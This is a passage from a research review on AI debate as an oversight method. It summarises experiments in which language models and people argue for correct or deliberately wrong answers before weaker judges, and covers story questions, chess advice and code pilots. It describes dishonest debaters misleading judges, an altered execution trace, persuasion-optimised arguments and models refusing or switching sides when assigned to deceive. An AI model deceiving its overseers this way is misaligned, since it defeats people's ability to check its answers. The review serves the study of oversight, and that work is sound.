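| Judge misread the question | 17 | 4 |
| Faulty question | 13 | 4 |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52 |

In another 8 per cent of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge stopped right after switching sides, so nobody could respond to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues note that a rule could prevent this and stop judges from deciding after a single round. They expect better debaters to miss less evidence, but they expect greater skill to make consultancy worse, because a dishonest adviser would hide evidence better.

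This reasoning may be too hopeful, since better training would also improve the dishonest debater. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too early, in which case 84 per cent is too high an estimate. The labels can't show whether this happened, because a researcher can look up evidence that an honest debater overlooked but would have to guess which untried lie might have worked.

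Irving and colleagues wanted judges to rule against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because even an honest debater can misread a story. Judges still usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied deliberately, thinking it would help.

Obfuscated arguments had caused the physics debates at OpenAI to fail, but they were not a significant problem here. Michael and colleagues mention several differences that might explain this, including that their debaters could point to evidence and their judges could ask questions. Their debates also needed only a few claims, each backed by a short passage, so a faulty step was harder to hide.

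### GPT-4 as the debater

When GPT-4 argued both sides, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies, and neither figure differed significantly from the corresponding figure for human debaters.

GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35 per cent of what it quoted in debates was repeated, compared with 3 per cent for people. In a GPT-4 debate about Pashkov, both sides kept returning to the line about the United States, each interpreting it differently. The judges also rated GPT-4 much lower than people for how well it answered its opponent.

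GPT-4 was even worse at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74 per cent of the time when it defended the right one. Judges learned to ask for a summary of the whole story, in which GPT-4 sometimes gave away the correct answer. Michael and colleagues suspect that it lied poorly partly because OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and honest. Irving and Askell had warned that a test is uninformative if the dishonest debater is weak.

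They read the four results as a trend. As debaters become more skilled, from GPT-4 to people, judges' accuracy rises from 78 to 84 per cent in debate and falls from 80 to 74 in consultancy. If the trend is real, debate will become more valuable as models improve. But the trend is based on only two levels of skill, and the differences could be due to chance. People and GPT-4 also differ in much more than skill, and the judges could use tricks against GPT-4 that would not have worked on a person.

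### From no benefit to a benefit

| | One argument each | With one reply | Live debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to five minutes per verdict | Quotations only |
| Length of exchange | Opening statements | Opening statements and replies | Until the judge stops |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly student debaters, practising for months |
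| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | The debaters themselves, in turn |
| Compared with | Same quotations, no arguments | Same quotations, no arguments | One adviser |

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for the different results, the first of which is access to the story. Judges who can skim the story may learn enough from it that the arguments add little, while judges who can't open it have to rely on the debaters. Among these three studies, only judges in the live debates were limited to short checked quotations, although Shah and colleagues describe judges on this task that way.

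Michael and colleagues also point to the debates' open-ended length. If the judge can always ask for another round, a debater can never count on having the last word, so lying is always risky. Parrish and colleagues had tested only part of this idea. They found that one written reply didn't help judges who could read the story, which is weak evidence about whether the threat of further replies helps judges who can't.

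The third explanation is that judges could ask questions. In the Pashkov debate, the judge's question about the "fat little Russian" led to a quotation that helped settle the matter. The main evidence for this explanation comes from the pilot debates in which the judge stayed silent, which Michael and colleagues describe only informally.

Differences in the people and the questions could matter just as much. The 2023 judges had also argued for wrong answers as debaters, so they knew the tactics involved, and they learned the correct answer after every session. The debaters had far more practice than the freelancers. The questions were chosen more strictly, which probably left fewer with a defensible wrong answer. None of the three studies varied any of these factors while holding the rest constant.

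The results are even harder to reconcile because the two studies used different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help judges who already have quotations from both sides, whereas Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposed debaters are better than one adviser, so their answers could both be right. Judges in the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues began at about 50 per cent and ended at 84, but much of that gain may have come from the quotations. Testing this would require giving judges the quotations from both sides without the story or any of the prose. Parrish and colleagues ran a version of this comparison in the pilot for their study of replies, but used the pilot to select judges and set the time limit. Michael and colleagues had no such condition, so their experiment can't show how much the arguing contributed.

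## Language models debating before human judges

GPT-4 argued so poorly in the experiment by Michael and colleagues that judges did no better with a debate than with a single adviser. A few months later, Khan and colleagues ran the first large trial of language models debating before human judges. They used better instructions and a newer model, and collected thousands of verdicts between November 2023 and January 2024. Judges were right 88 per cent of the time with a debate, 78 per cent with a single adviser, and 60 per cent without help. The strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, has long been superseded, so the trial is a better guide to the method than to how current models would perform.

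### How the debates worked

Like Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues hid a story from the judge and used only hard questions that every careful reader had answered correctly. One debater defended the correct answer, and the other defended the most tempting wrong one.

Each debate had three rounds. In every round both debaters wrote at the same time, seeing only what the other had written in earlier rounds. Their instructions were to present their case in the first round, criticise the opponent's case in the second and answer criticism in the third. Without these instructions they often repeated themselves. Debaters could write up to 150 words per round and consultants up to 300, so a transcript had at most 900 words in either format.

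Software again checked the quotations, and human judges saw genuine ones in green and all others in yellow. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes a similar tool for debates about the same stories.

Machine judges tend to favour an answer because of where it appears. Khan and colleagues therefore had them judge each debate twice, with the two sides swapped the second time. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after the swap while remaining more than 98 per cent confident. Human judges, who saw the answers in random order, showed little of this bias when they read debates.

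The human judge read a finished transcript in static sessions, but could question the debaters or the consultant between rounds in interactive sessions. In static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions instead.

The researchers hired 30 judges at $35 an hour and trained them for a week on easier questions, showing them the correct answers afterwards. They kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and wrote the best explanations. They did not choose judges for their accuracy, because developers who need debate won't have the correct answers. After training, the judges never learned whether their verdicts were right, whereas those in the study by Michael and colleagues found out after every session.

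### Making debaters more persuasive

Khan and colleagues wanted to know what might happen if developers trained models to win debates. They used two methods to get more persuasive arguments out of existing models without training them further.

In best-of-*N* sampling, the debater writes *N* versions of its next argument. A second model, which can't see the story, reads each version alongside a dummy reply containing only a claim that the opponent is wrong. It then estimates how likely it would be to choose the debater's answer, and the debater uses the version with the highest estimate. In one example, a debater argued that a story's narrator did not see a certain con man as a hero. The second model gave one version of the argument a 99.98 per cent chance of winning and another 95.4 per cent.

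The other method is critique and refinement. A critic that has read the story writes several criticisms of a draft, another model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft. Best-of-*N* sampling produced more persuasive debaters with the same number of model calls, and the main human trial used it with 16 versions. Neither method uses the correct answer, so both reward whatever sounds convincing.

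To measure persuasiveness, the researchers held a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of sampling and critique. Opponents debated 291 questions and then swapped sides, so that each had to defend both answers. The results gave every debater an Elo rating, a measure of skill that comes from chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win a share of

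1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400</sup>)

of their debates. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling had a rating of 141, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 had 79, and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16 had −60. Zero was the rating of Claude 2.1 with no extra sampling. By this formula, GPT-4-Turbo should win 59 per cent of its debates against the version of Claude rated 79, and 76 per cent against GPT-3.5.

Khan and colleagues chose instructions that raised these ratings, not ones that raised judge accuracy. A debater that gives up whenever it has the wrong answer makes the judge more accurate but gets a lower rating.

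Debaters won more often when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive.

### What the judges got right

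| Help given to the judge | Human judges (% correct) | Machine judge (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |
| Whole story | about 89 or higher | 92.5 |

The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgments on 47 questions. Debate's advantage over consultancy was significant in static sessions (*p* = 0.001) and barely significant in interactive ones (*p* = 0.048). But several judges answered each question, so there were far fewer than 953 independent cases. The 60 per cent figure comes from 480 judgments on 24 different questions, which makes the 28-point gain from debate less certain than the ten-point difference between debate and consultancy.

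Khan and colleagues took the 89 per cent figure from Pang and colleagues' readers, who were tested on all the hard questions in the collection. Khan and colleagues' own human judges did not read the stories. People with the whole story would probably score higher than 89 per cent on questions that every careful reader had already answered correctly.

Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy matches the one Michael and colleagues found with human debaters. Michael and colleagues had suggested that judges' questions were one reason for debate's success, but here judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. Perhaps questions matter less when the number of rounds is fixed, because a judge who gets a poor answer can't keep pressing. In a survey, 44 per cent of the judges who replied said that more than three rounds would be useful.

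Khan and colleagues found that judges were better calibrated in debates than in consultancies, though somewhat underconfident in debates. In static debates, judges gave about 65 per cent of their verdicts with at least 75 per cent confidence, and 94 per cent of those were correct. Combining several judges' verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to between 95 and 98 per cent. Each judge had read a separately generated debate, so combining verdicts may have cancelled out judges' mistakes or poor performances by the honest debater.

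The researchers also read the transcripts for all 161 wrong verdicts. In 67 per cent of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater chose its quotations badly, often missing one that would have settled the question. In 74 per cent of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. These were also the most common causes of error with human debaters and consultants.

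### The ten human experiments

The main trial was the eighth of ten experiments. Each used new questions, because a judge who had already read about a story could no longer judge it fairly.

| Experiment | Questions | Judgments | What the researchers tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 567 | GPT-4 without extra sampling or critique |
| 2 | 16 | 152 | GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-4 sampling |
| 3 | 16 | 170 | Instructions that encouraged more conflict |
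| 4 | 16 | 336 | Critique and refinement, in debates only |
| 5 | 32 | 578 | Arguments of 80–110 words and of 300–350 words |
| 6 | 16 | 318 | Twice the word limit for consultants |
| 7 | 16 | 241 | More persuasive models in interactive sessions |
| 8 | 47 | 953 | Main trial, with best-of-16 sampling |
| 9 | 24 | 480 | No transcript |
| 10 | 32 | 519 | Less persuasive debaters |

The pilots led to two main changes. The first five did not control for the total length of the transcript, so debate might have done better only because judges had more to read. In the sixth, Khan and colleagues gave consultants twice as many words per argument as debaters, and debate still did better. They also changed the model that selected the arguments, from a version of GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and finally GPT-4-Turbo, because selection worked best when the selecting model matched the machine judge.

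Human accuracy in static debates was between 86 and 92 per cent in all the experiments with GPT-4 models. This includes the first pilot, which used GPT-4 with no extra sampling and in which debate also beat consultancy. More persuasive arguments therefore can't explain why GPT-4 debates helped these judges but not those in the study by Michael and colleagues. The new instructions are a more likely reason, particularly the private space they gave debaters to plan each argument, which raised ratings considerably in a separate test. This is still a guess, because the judges and the number of rounds also differed.

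### Do stronger debaters help human judges?

Only the tenth experiment tested weaker debaters before human judges. It used Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, with the ratings of 79 and −60 given above. Judges were less accurate with either model than in any experiment with GPT-4 models. This supports the claim that stronger debaters help, but the experiment had only 32 questions, which differed from those in the main trial.

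The results don't follow the ratings closely either. Claude 2.1 was rated 139 points above GPT-3.5 and only 62 below GPT-4-Turbo, but judges did about equally well with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Khan and colleagues concluded that human and machine judges find different things persuasive. If so, arguments selected because they persuade a machine may not be more persuasive to people.

The comparison also doesn't isolate persuasiveness. In the tournament, stronger debaters used more and longer genuine quotations and made quotations up less often. GPT-4-Turbo may have helped the judges because it was better at finding evidence in a long story, not because it argued more persuasively. Comparing the same model with and without best-of-16 sampling, on the same questions and with the same judges, would separate the two explanations, but none of the ten experiments did this.

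Studies with machine judges have found a weaker link between persuasiveness and accuracy. Radhakrishnan saw no strong relationship between debaters' ratings and accuracy on the same task. Kenton and colleagues found that best-of-4 sampling raised a debater's rating without making the judge significantly more accurate. Across models, stronger debaters did lead to higher accuracy, but the effect was small and appeared mainly when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also note that the trend reported by Khan and colleagues is unclear among GPT-4-level debaters. There is therefore better evidence that accuracy improves when a strong model replaces a weak one than when a strong model is made more persuasive.

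### Would the quotations alone have been enough?

Khan and colleagues tested how quotes and arguments affect accuracy, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was much more accurate when debaters could only quote than when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Arguments helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. The researchers kept arguments in their main trial because arguments are more natural for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

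They did not repeat the test with people. But 81 per cent of the judges who answered the survey said they relied mostly on quotations, and Parrish and colleagues had found that written arguments added nothing to selected quotations when judges could skim the story. These results suggest that much, and perhaps all, of the gain from 60 to 88 per cent came from the quotations.

Debate could still be what helped the judges, since opponents with opposite aims chose the quotations. In the digit game, two programs similarly helped the judge by revealing pixels, without making any arguments. It remains doubtful whether the debaters' replies to each other added anything.

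Arnesen and colleagues tested this by separating the parts of a debate. They trained a small model to debate about the same stories, and trained a version of GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from the two earlier studies to act as the judge. The judge was right 68 per cent of the time with one consultant, and 72 per cent when they averaged its verdicts from two separate consultancies, one for each answer. Accuracy reached 75 per cent when the judge read both one-sided cases together, and 77 per cent in a debate, where each side could respond to the other. Seeing both cases therefore accounted for seven of the nine percentage points between consultancy and debate.

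The other studies with machine judges also found no clear benefit from longer debates. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Khan and colleagues found that machine judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and that weaker judges got worse as the debate went on. Human judges may benefit more from debaters' replies, but nobody has compared how they do after a debate between these models and after reading two independent cases from them.

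### A consultant that chooses its own answer

Debate's lead also depends on how weak the consultancy condition is. Arnesen and colleagues point out that the machine judge in the trial by Khan and colleagues agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 per cent of the time. Its accuracy of 54 per cent therefore mostly measures how readily it agreed.

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that the consultant should choose which answer to defend. Developers would train it to be as convincing as possible, so if true answers are easier to defend, even a deceptive consultant would have to choose them. Roger notes that the consultants in Khan and colleagues' trial were much more convincing when defending the correct answer, even after best-of-*N* sampling, and estimates a 70 per cent chance that a trained open consultant would beat debate on these stories.

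One of the researchers who had used ordinary consultancy replied that its purpose was to compare how much information the judge gets from each method, which is easiest if both start from even odds. A fair comparison for open consultancy would therefore be a debate in which the model also chooses its answer. Another commenter doubted that true answers are easier to defend than false ones when no opponent can expose the false ones.

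Kenton and colleagues tested both open formats without training the models. On questions about hidden texts, the model chose the correct answer 88 per cent of the time, and judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. But when the model chose wrongly, judges noticed much more often in open debate than in open consultancy. Open consultancy is therefore better for getting answers from a model that is usually right. Catching the model's mistakes matters more if the verdicts will be used to train it, and debate is better for that.

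### When the judge can read everything

Khan and colleagues had first tried debate on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. They had GPT-4 debate and judge questions from ten standard tests, and it did worse than when it answered them directly, except on a test of common misconceptions. Using the weaker Claude 2 to judge GPT-4 debaters also brought no improvement. On very hard science questions, the debaters often didn't know enough to make a persuasive case.

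In the broader study by Kenton and colleagues, debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. When a text was hidden from the judge, debate also beat letting the judge guess, except with the weakest judge. Judges did better still when they could read the text. On tasks with no hidden text, debate had little or no advantage over a judge answering alone.

In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* (2024), Irving said of these studies that researchers need to ask in what way the debaters know more than the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest that some of debate's gains on the hidden stories came from retrieving evidence, not from checking arguments better.

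But debate can help even when no text is hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticise it, while a weaker judge could see the whole problem. With newer models than those of 2024, the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Carro and colleagues also found that debates between newer models helped human judges when nothing was hidden. The failures Khan and colleagues saw without an information gap may be partly due to the models of the time.

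The questions also had unusually clear answers, because Khan and colleagues had removed every question on which careful readers disagreed. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Quanta Magazine that results on such questions may not carry over to matters where the answer is less certain.

### Debaters trained to be truthful

Michael and colleagues had suspected that training in honesty made GPT-4 a poor liar. Similar training could have given the honest debater in this trial an advantage unrelated to debate. Models defending a wrong answer often conceded, even when Khan and colleagues told them not to. When the researchers gave the dishonest debater tips on deception, judges became more accurate, usually because the debater admitted its answer was wrong.

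Khan and colleagues reduced concessions by giving both debaters the same instructions and having each repeat its assigned answer before starting. They also chose stories partly because a long narrative usually contains some real evidence for a tempting wrong answer. No instructions stopped the concessions on general-knowledge tests, where a wrong answer is harder to defend.

Even if it doesn't concede, a model may argue less well for something it doesn't believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that the models tested were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5 per cent of the story questions correctly when it could read the text, so the honest debater was nearly always defending what the model believed. To separate the effect of truth from the effect of belief, researchers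 would have to look at the questions that the debaters themselves get wrong. The open debates run by Kenton and colleagues come close to this test. Judges were less accurate when the model had chosen the wrong answer, as we would expect if they were following its beliefs, but those questions were probably also harder.

In debates, the honest side's advantage grew with the debaters' ratings, which suggests that honesty training doesn't fully explain it. If the honest side won only because the models had little practice at lying, selecting their most persuasive arguments should have reduced its advantage, as it did with consultants, whose wrong answers gained the most from the selection. But selection can only choose among the lies the model will write. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both suggested repeating the work with models trained to be helpful but not honest, which neither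 group did.

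## Chess advice and program code for judges without the skill

The judges in the story debates lacked access to the text rather than a skill, which Michael and colleagues acknowledged is a limited kind of expertise gap. The physics debates at OpenAI had involved a gap in understanding, but the team published no accuracy figures. Two small trials in 2023 and 2024 tested a gap in skill using chess and program code. In both, the judge could see the whole board or program but was less able than the advisers to work out what would happen next.

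### Three chess advisers, two of them lying

Members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, played the chess games in autumn 2023. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reports the first game. Zane based the rules on a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Player A tries to beat a stronger opponent, B. Three advisers, all stronger than B, recommend moves and explain them. One wants A to win and two want A to lose. A makes the final choice of every move without being told which adviser wants A to win. The game is meant to resemble the position of people who ask AI systems how to make AI safe and can't tell which answers to trust.

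The advisers could not use chess programs, because they would then be recommending moves without knowing the reasons for them. Given enough time, A could also have asked the advisers to play the position out against each other and then copied the winner. This would have made lying almost useless, since a dishonest adviser could win those games only by finding good moves. The organiser banned it because people choosing a safety plan can't test it on another planet first. Readers pointed out that the ban on playing positions out is hard to enforce, because an argument about a move already consists of claims about what each side would play next and becomes a game if it goes on long enough.

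| | Alex's game | Max's game |
|---|---|---|
| Player's strength | About 800–900 (US federation scale) | New to chess |
| Advisers' strength | About 1500–1600 (US federation scale) | About 1900 (Chess.com scale) |
| Computer opponent | Komodo 12, labelled 1600 | Komodo 10, labelled 1400 |
| Result | Won | Lost |
| Player's guess afterwards | 70% sure that a liar was the honest adviser | Identified both liars, once told there were two |

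Zane thought Komodo 12 really played at about 1200 to 1300. By the Elo formula, an opponent rated 1250 should score 91 per cent against a player rated 850, and an adviser rated 1550 should score 85 per cent against the opponent rated 1250. Alex would probably have lost without advice, although these ratings are rough guesses.

The game took about two and a half hours, with everyone typing in a group chat. The two liars, Adam and Aphyer, used different strategies. Adam pushed weak moves fairly early, including Alex's first big mistake, and lost Alex's trust. Aphyer gave mostly good advice and planned to betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly after move 25 that he never got the chance. At move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an aggressive queen move. Aphyer also thought it was the best move, so he made up a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played something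 safer. Later analysis with a chess program showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the lie had saved Alex from a possibly losing blunder.

If Alex had been judging a debate, he would have chosen Aphyer, and training on that verdict would have rewarded a debater for building trust to abuse it. He won the game because he focused on judging the moves rather than the advisers. He asked whether each suggestion left him better off than the alternatives, gave extra weight to moves that all three advisers supported, and avoided positions that looked risky. He said he could recognise good moves he would not have come up with himself.

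His caution also made it harder for the honest adviser to help. At move 30, Zane recommended a sacrifice that led to an easily won endgame, but everyone was suspicious of it because a dishonest adviser might also tell a player to give up material. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should keep quiet about good moves that look like sabotage. This might win more trust, but the adviser would be withholding some of their beliefs from the player.

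Zane found Alex's win mildly encouraging but noted that the gap in skill was smaller than intended, that the liars had spent half the game giving good advice, and that a hostile AI would be unlikely to rescue its victim by accident. Aphyer thought he had played his role too badly for us to learn much about a superhuman AI from the game.

### What a beginner can't follow

Max's advisers were much further above him in skill, and the organiser found that he and they could hardly discuss anything more than one or two moves ahead. To follow a longer line, the listener has to picture the board after every move and see why the opponent has no better reply. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so two moves by each side can be played in roughly 800,000 ways. Experienced players see at once that nearly all of these are bad, but a beginner doesn't, and so can't tell whether a claim like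 "you play this, then White has to play that" is true.

The advisers therefore fell back on general strategy, which made it harder for Conor, the honest one, to show that his suggestions were better. At move 17 he wanted to trade queens, while the liars, Blake and Henri, wanted to move a knight. A player can defend either choice with a reasonable principle, such as simplifying the position or keeping up the attack. Max couldn't follow the details that determine which principle applies, and he moved the knight.

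The rules of the physics debates were meant to narrow each dispute to a claim small enough for the judge to check. Chess has such claims, since even a beginner can see that a queen has been captured. But the honest adviser may need to explain six moves to get to a claim like that, and a listener who gets lost after two has to take the rest on trust.

A much simpler move decided the game. At move 22, Blake suggested taking a rook with a knight, but Conor insisted that this was a terrible blunder. Max, short of time, took the rook at once, and White captured his queen on the next move. The organiser blamed the loss mainly on the clock. Max also believed that only one adviser was lying. If that had been true, any move that two advisers recommended would have had at least one honest supporter, so he had good reason to trust Blake and Henri whenever they agreed.

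Max was also unsure of chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one his advisers meant. Readers disagreed about whether this spoiled the test. Some argued that confusion is part of the real problem, because people supervising advanced AI will also misunderstand things, and a good adviser should anticipate it. Others replied that a complete beginner might lose even with three honest advisers, in which case the loss would not be evidence about deception. The trial included no games with three honest advisers, though a few would have helped to settle this. Zane later said he organised only two games.

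### Questioning two advisers about one position

Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, invited LessWrong readers to try shorter exercises. He chose single chess positions and wrote the arguments of two imaginary AI advisers, at least one of which was deceptive. In one exercise, White could move a pawn one square or two. Adviser C recommended one square, to defend the pawn beside it, while Adviser D recommended two, to prepare an attack. Readers could question both advisers before choosing a move.

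One reader questioned C and D at length, pretending at one point to have rejected both moves to see how they would react. The reader then chose D's move, the wrong one, with about 75 per cent confidence. According to Willis's computer evaluations, C's move would have left White about two pawns ahead (+2), and D's about two pawns behind (−2).

D had claimed that if Black captured a certain pawn, White could win a rook for a less valuable piece. The reader checked and saw that White would come out ahead in material. Black would still have the better position, but the reader couldn't see why, even after looking six moves ahead with the computer's help. All the reader's trick questions had been about a different reply by Black. Willis said that asking C about D's claim would have revealed that C and D disagreed.

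C couldn't raise the objection itself, because under Willis's rules the advisers could answer readers' questions but not respond to each other. This made the exercise closer to two separate consultancies than to a debate.

Willis's other exercise did include replies, and at least one reader turned away from the honest adviser because its defence was so thorough. This reader, rated about 1450 on Chess.com, at first leaned towards the correct move. The honest adviser then defended it with a long sequence that the reader couldn't check. The reader began to suspect a trick and switched to the wrong move while still half agreeing with the correct one. A reader rated about 1400 leaned towards the honest adviser in both exercises because the deceptive advisers had left out some of the opponent's obvious responses.

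The exercise with replies had other problems. The two moves were so close in strength that a player rated 2100 preferred the wrong one. Another reader guessed the right one partly because it looked like a computer's choice. Still, single positions are a better basis for an experiment than whole games. A chess program supplies the correct answer, each position gives a separate verdict, and the judge can't learn whom to trust from how earlier advice turned out. In January 2024, Land proposed a similar game, in which advisers discuss individual moves and the player then sees the best answer. It does not seem to have led to any published results.

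### What does this function return?

The New York University group that had run the story debates then tried program code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (Rein, 2024) describes two pilots with five judges who had no programming experience but knew the debate format from judging for Khan and colleagues. Each judge saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the function would return. The judges could question the models and search the web.

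Rein compared debate with consultancy, in which each consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer. Rein also used consultancy to check whether the experiment was valid. The aim was to study models that understand far more than the judge and can exploit the difference. If a dishonest consultant can't fool the judge, the experiment hasn't created that situation.

The first pilot used GPT-4-Turbo as the debater and questions from HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems. One function counts the even and odd palindromes, numbers that read the same backwards, from 1 to 11. The correct output is four even and six odd. The wrong answer was ten even and two odd, which is impossible because the range contains only eleven numbers. The debater defending the wrong answer first argued that even numbers are more likely to be palindromes, then contradicted itself, and finally conceded that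 its answer was implausible.

Another function counts the sentences that begin with the word "I". Given "Hello world", it returns 0. A consultant who had to defend the answer 1 told the judge that "the essence of the function lies in its abstract evaluative condition". When the judge kept asking for a concrete reason, the consultant talked about metaphor and interpretation. The judge correctly concluded that the consultant had no evidence.

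Both mistakes in the first pilot's debates were on the same question, which had a more tempting wrong answer. The function takes the number 8 and a "base" of 3, and looks as if it converts 8 to base 3, which would give 22. But it subtracts 3 at each step where a real conversion would divide by 3, so it returns 222. A judge who understands what the function appears to do, or looks up base 3 online, is more likely to get this wrong than one who works through each line.

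The judges did so well in the first pilot that Rein switched to harder problems from another collection, APPS, and to the model Claude 3 Opus. The models also received an execution trace, a record of the program's variables at each step. For the dishonest side, another copy of Claude altered the trace to support the wrong output. Rein hoped the traces would make the arguments more concrete, but they helped only slightly. One dishonest consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5 and wouldn't explain how.

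### Ten sessions in each condition

| Questions | Format | Correct verdicts | 95% range for true accuracy | Average probability on correct answer (%) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Debate | 8 of 10 | 44–97% | 75.5 | 5.5 |
| Easier | Consultancy | 10 of 10 | 69–100% | 82 | 7.4 |
| Harder | Debate | 8 of 10 | 44–97% | 65.5 | 7.6 |
| Harder | Consultancy | 9 of 10 | 55–99.7% | 70 | 8.1 |

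Judges were right in 80 per cent of debates in both pilots, and in 100 per cent of consultancies in the first pilot and 90 per cent in the second. The ranges, calculated here from Rein's counts, are wide because each rate comes from only ten sessions. A judge whose true accuracy was 69 per cent would get ten out of ten about 2.5 per cent of the time, so a perfect score can't rule out accuracy that low. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least eight out of ten about 5.5 per cent of the time.

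Across the pilots, judges reached the correct verdict in 16 of 20 debate sessions and 19 of 20 consultancy sessions. If the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time. Even these calculations overstate the evidence, because they treat every session as independent. In each pilot, the same five people answered the same four questions, so one confusing question or one careless judge could affect several results.

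The number of dishonest consultants can also be worked out from Rein's averages. In the harder pilot, judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 65.6 per cent with honest consultants, 87.5 per cent with dishonest ones and 70 per cent overall, which is possible only if eight of the ten consultants were honest and two were dishonest. Judges must have been right both times the consultant was lying, since a wrong verdict in either session would have pulled the average below 87.5. Their one mistake therefore came after honest advice. The same calculation for the easier pilot gives five honest and five dishonest consultants, and judges were right every time, so dishonest consultants fooled no judge in seven sessions across the two pilots.

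### A failed debate or a failed experiment?

Rein concluded that the setting was invalid and that the result should not count against debate, because the models could not or would not argue well for wrong answers. GPT-4-Turbo stayed vague even when Rein's prompts asked for specific statements about the code. Claude refused to take part if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so Rein had to remove those hints. Even then, Claude often refused or switched to the correct side on easy questions, where it knew the answer. It did this less on harder questions, but the honest debater made many more mistakes on them. No level of difficulty gave Rein both a reliable honest debater and the convincing dishonest one that Irving and Askell had called for. The cause was probably honesty training, which Michael and colleagues had also suspected in GPT-4.

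Shah and colleagues, in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety report, describe the same pilots as having "mostly negative findings". That fairly describes the attempt to build the experiment, and the pilots gave no sign that debate helped. But Rein's reading is better as an account of the evidence about debate itself, because the sample was tiny and the pilots included no judges working without help. At least one judge reached the answer by working through the code step by step, so the models may not have had much of an advantage to exploit. Shah and colleagues also describe the work as applying RLHF, but Rein did not train any models. The models had already been through RLHF, which was a large part of the problem.

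Rein's test of validity also has a weakness. If researchers discard every setting in which judges see through a dishonest consultant, they keep only those in which consultancy does badly, which tends to make debate look better by comparison. Finding a consultant who can fool people is a sensible way to show that an expertise gap exists, but researchers should then compare debate against judges working alone or against people who can program, rather than against consultancy.

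The pilots also exposed a problem with the search box. A highly capable liar could invent a fully consistent set of false Python rules, and a judge who can't program would need an outside source to catch the lie. But judges made only one or two searches per session, and some of these were useless, such as searching for a variable name that meant nothing outside the function. One reader suggested asking both models what to search for. An honest debater could then point to a page that contradicts the opponent, much as debaters in the story experiments pointed to a verified quotation.

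Rein listed approaches the group had not tried, including training GPT-4 for the task and using a model trained to be helpful but not honest. He also proposed that researchers deliberately build and study models that mislead people, known as model organisms of misalignment. A reader suggested that blocking a model's tendency to refuse might be enough. Another replied that a model willing to lie still has to debate well.

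Nobody seems to have repeated the chess games or the code pilots with 2026 models and human judges. Newer models should make fewer mistakes on short functions, which would help the honest side, but a new trial would still need a debater that can and will mislead. Elasky and colleagues used newer models on code, but with machine judges. In the closest recent test with human judges, Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate science topics before 507 lay people.

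## Judges who already hold a belief

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe what they want to hear. The story experiments provide little evidence about this, because the judges started without an opinion.

### Claims about COVID-19 and the climate

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues screened 650 people on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, and selected 68 as judges based on their opinions. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. The judges had to decide whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles.

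Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating. They then either followed a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or talked to a single copy, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Both formats lasted three rounds. The models had reference sources to cite, and judges could ask questions before answering again. Rahman and colleagues collected 448 sessions in each format.

| Judges | Format | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
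|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2 | 71.1 |
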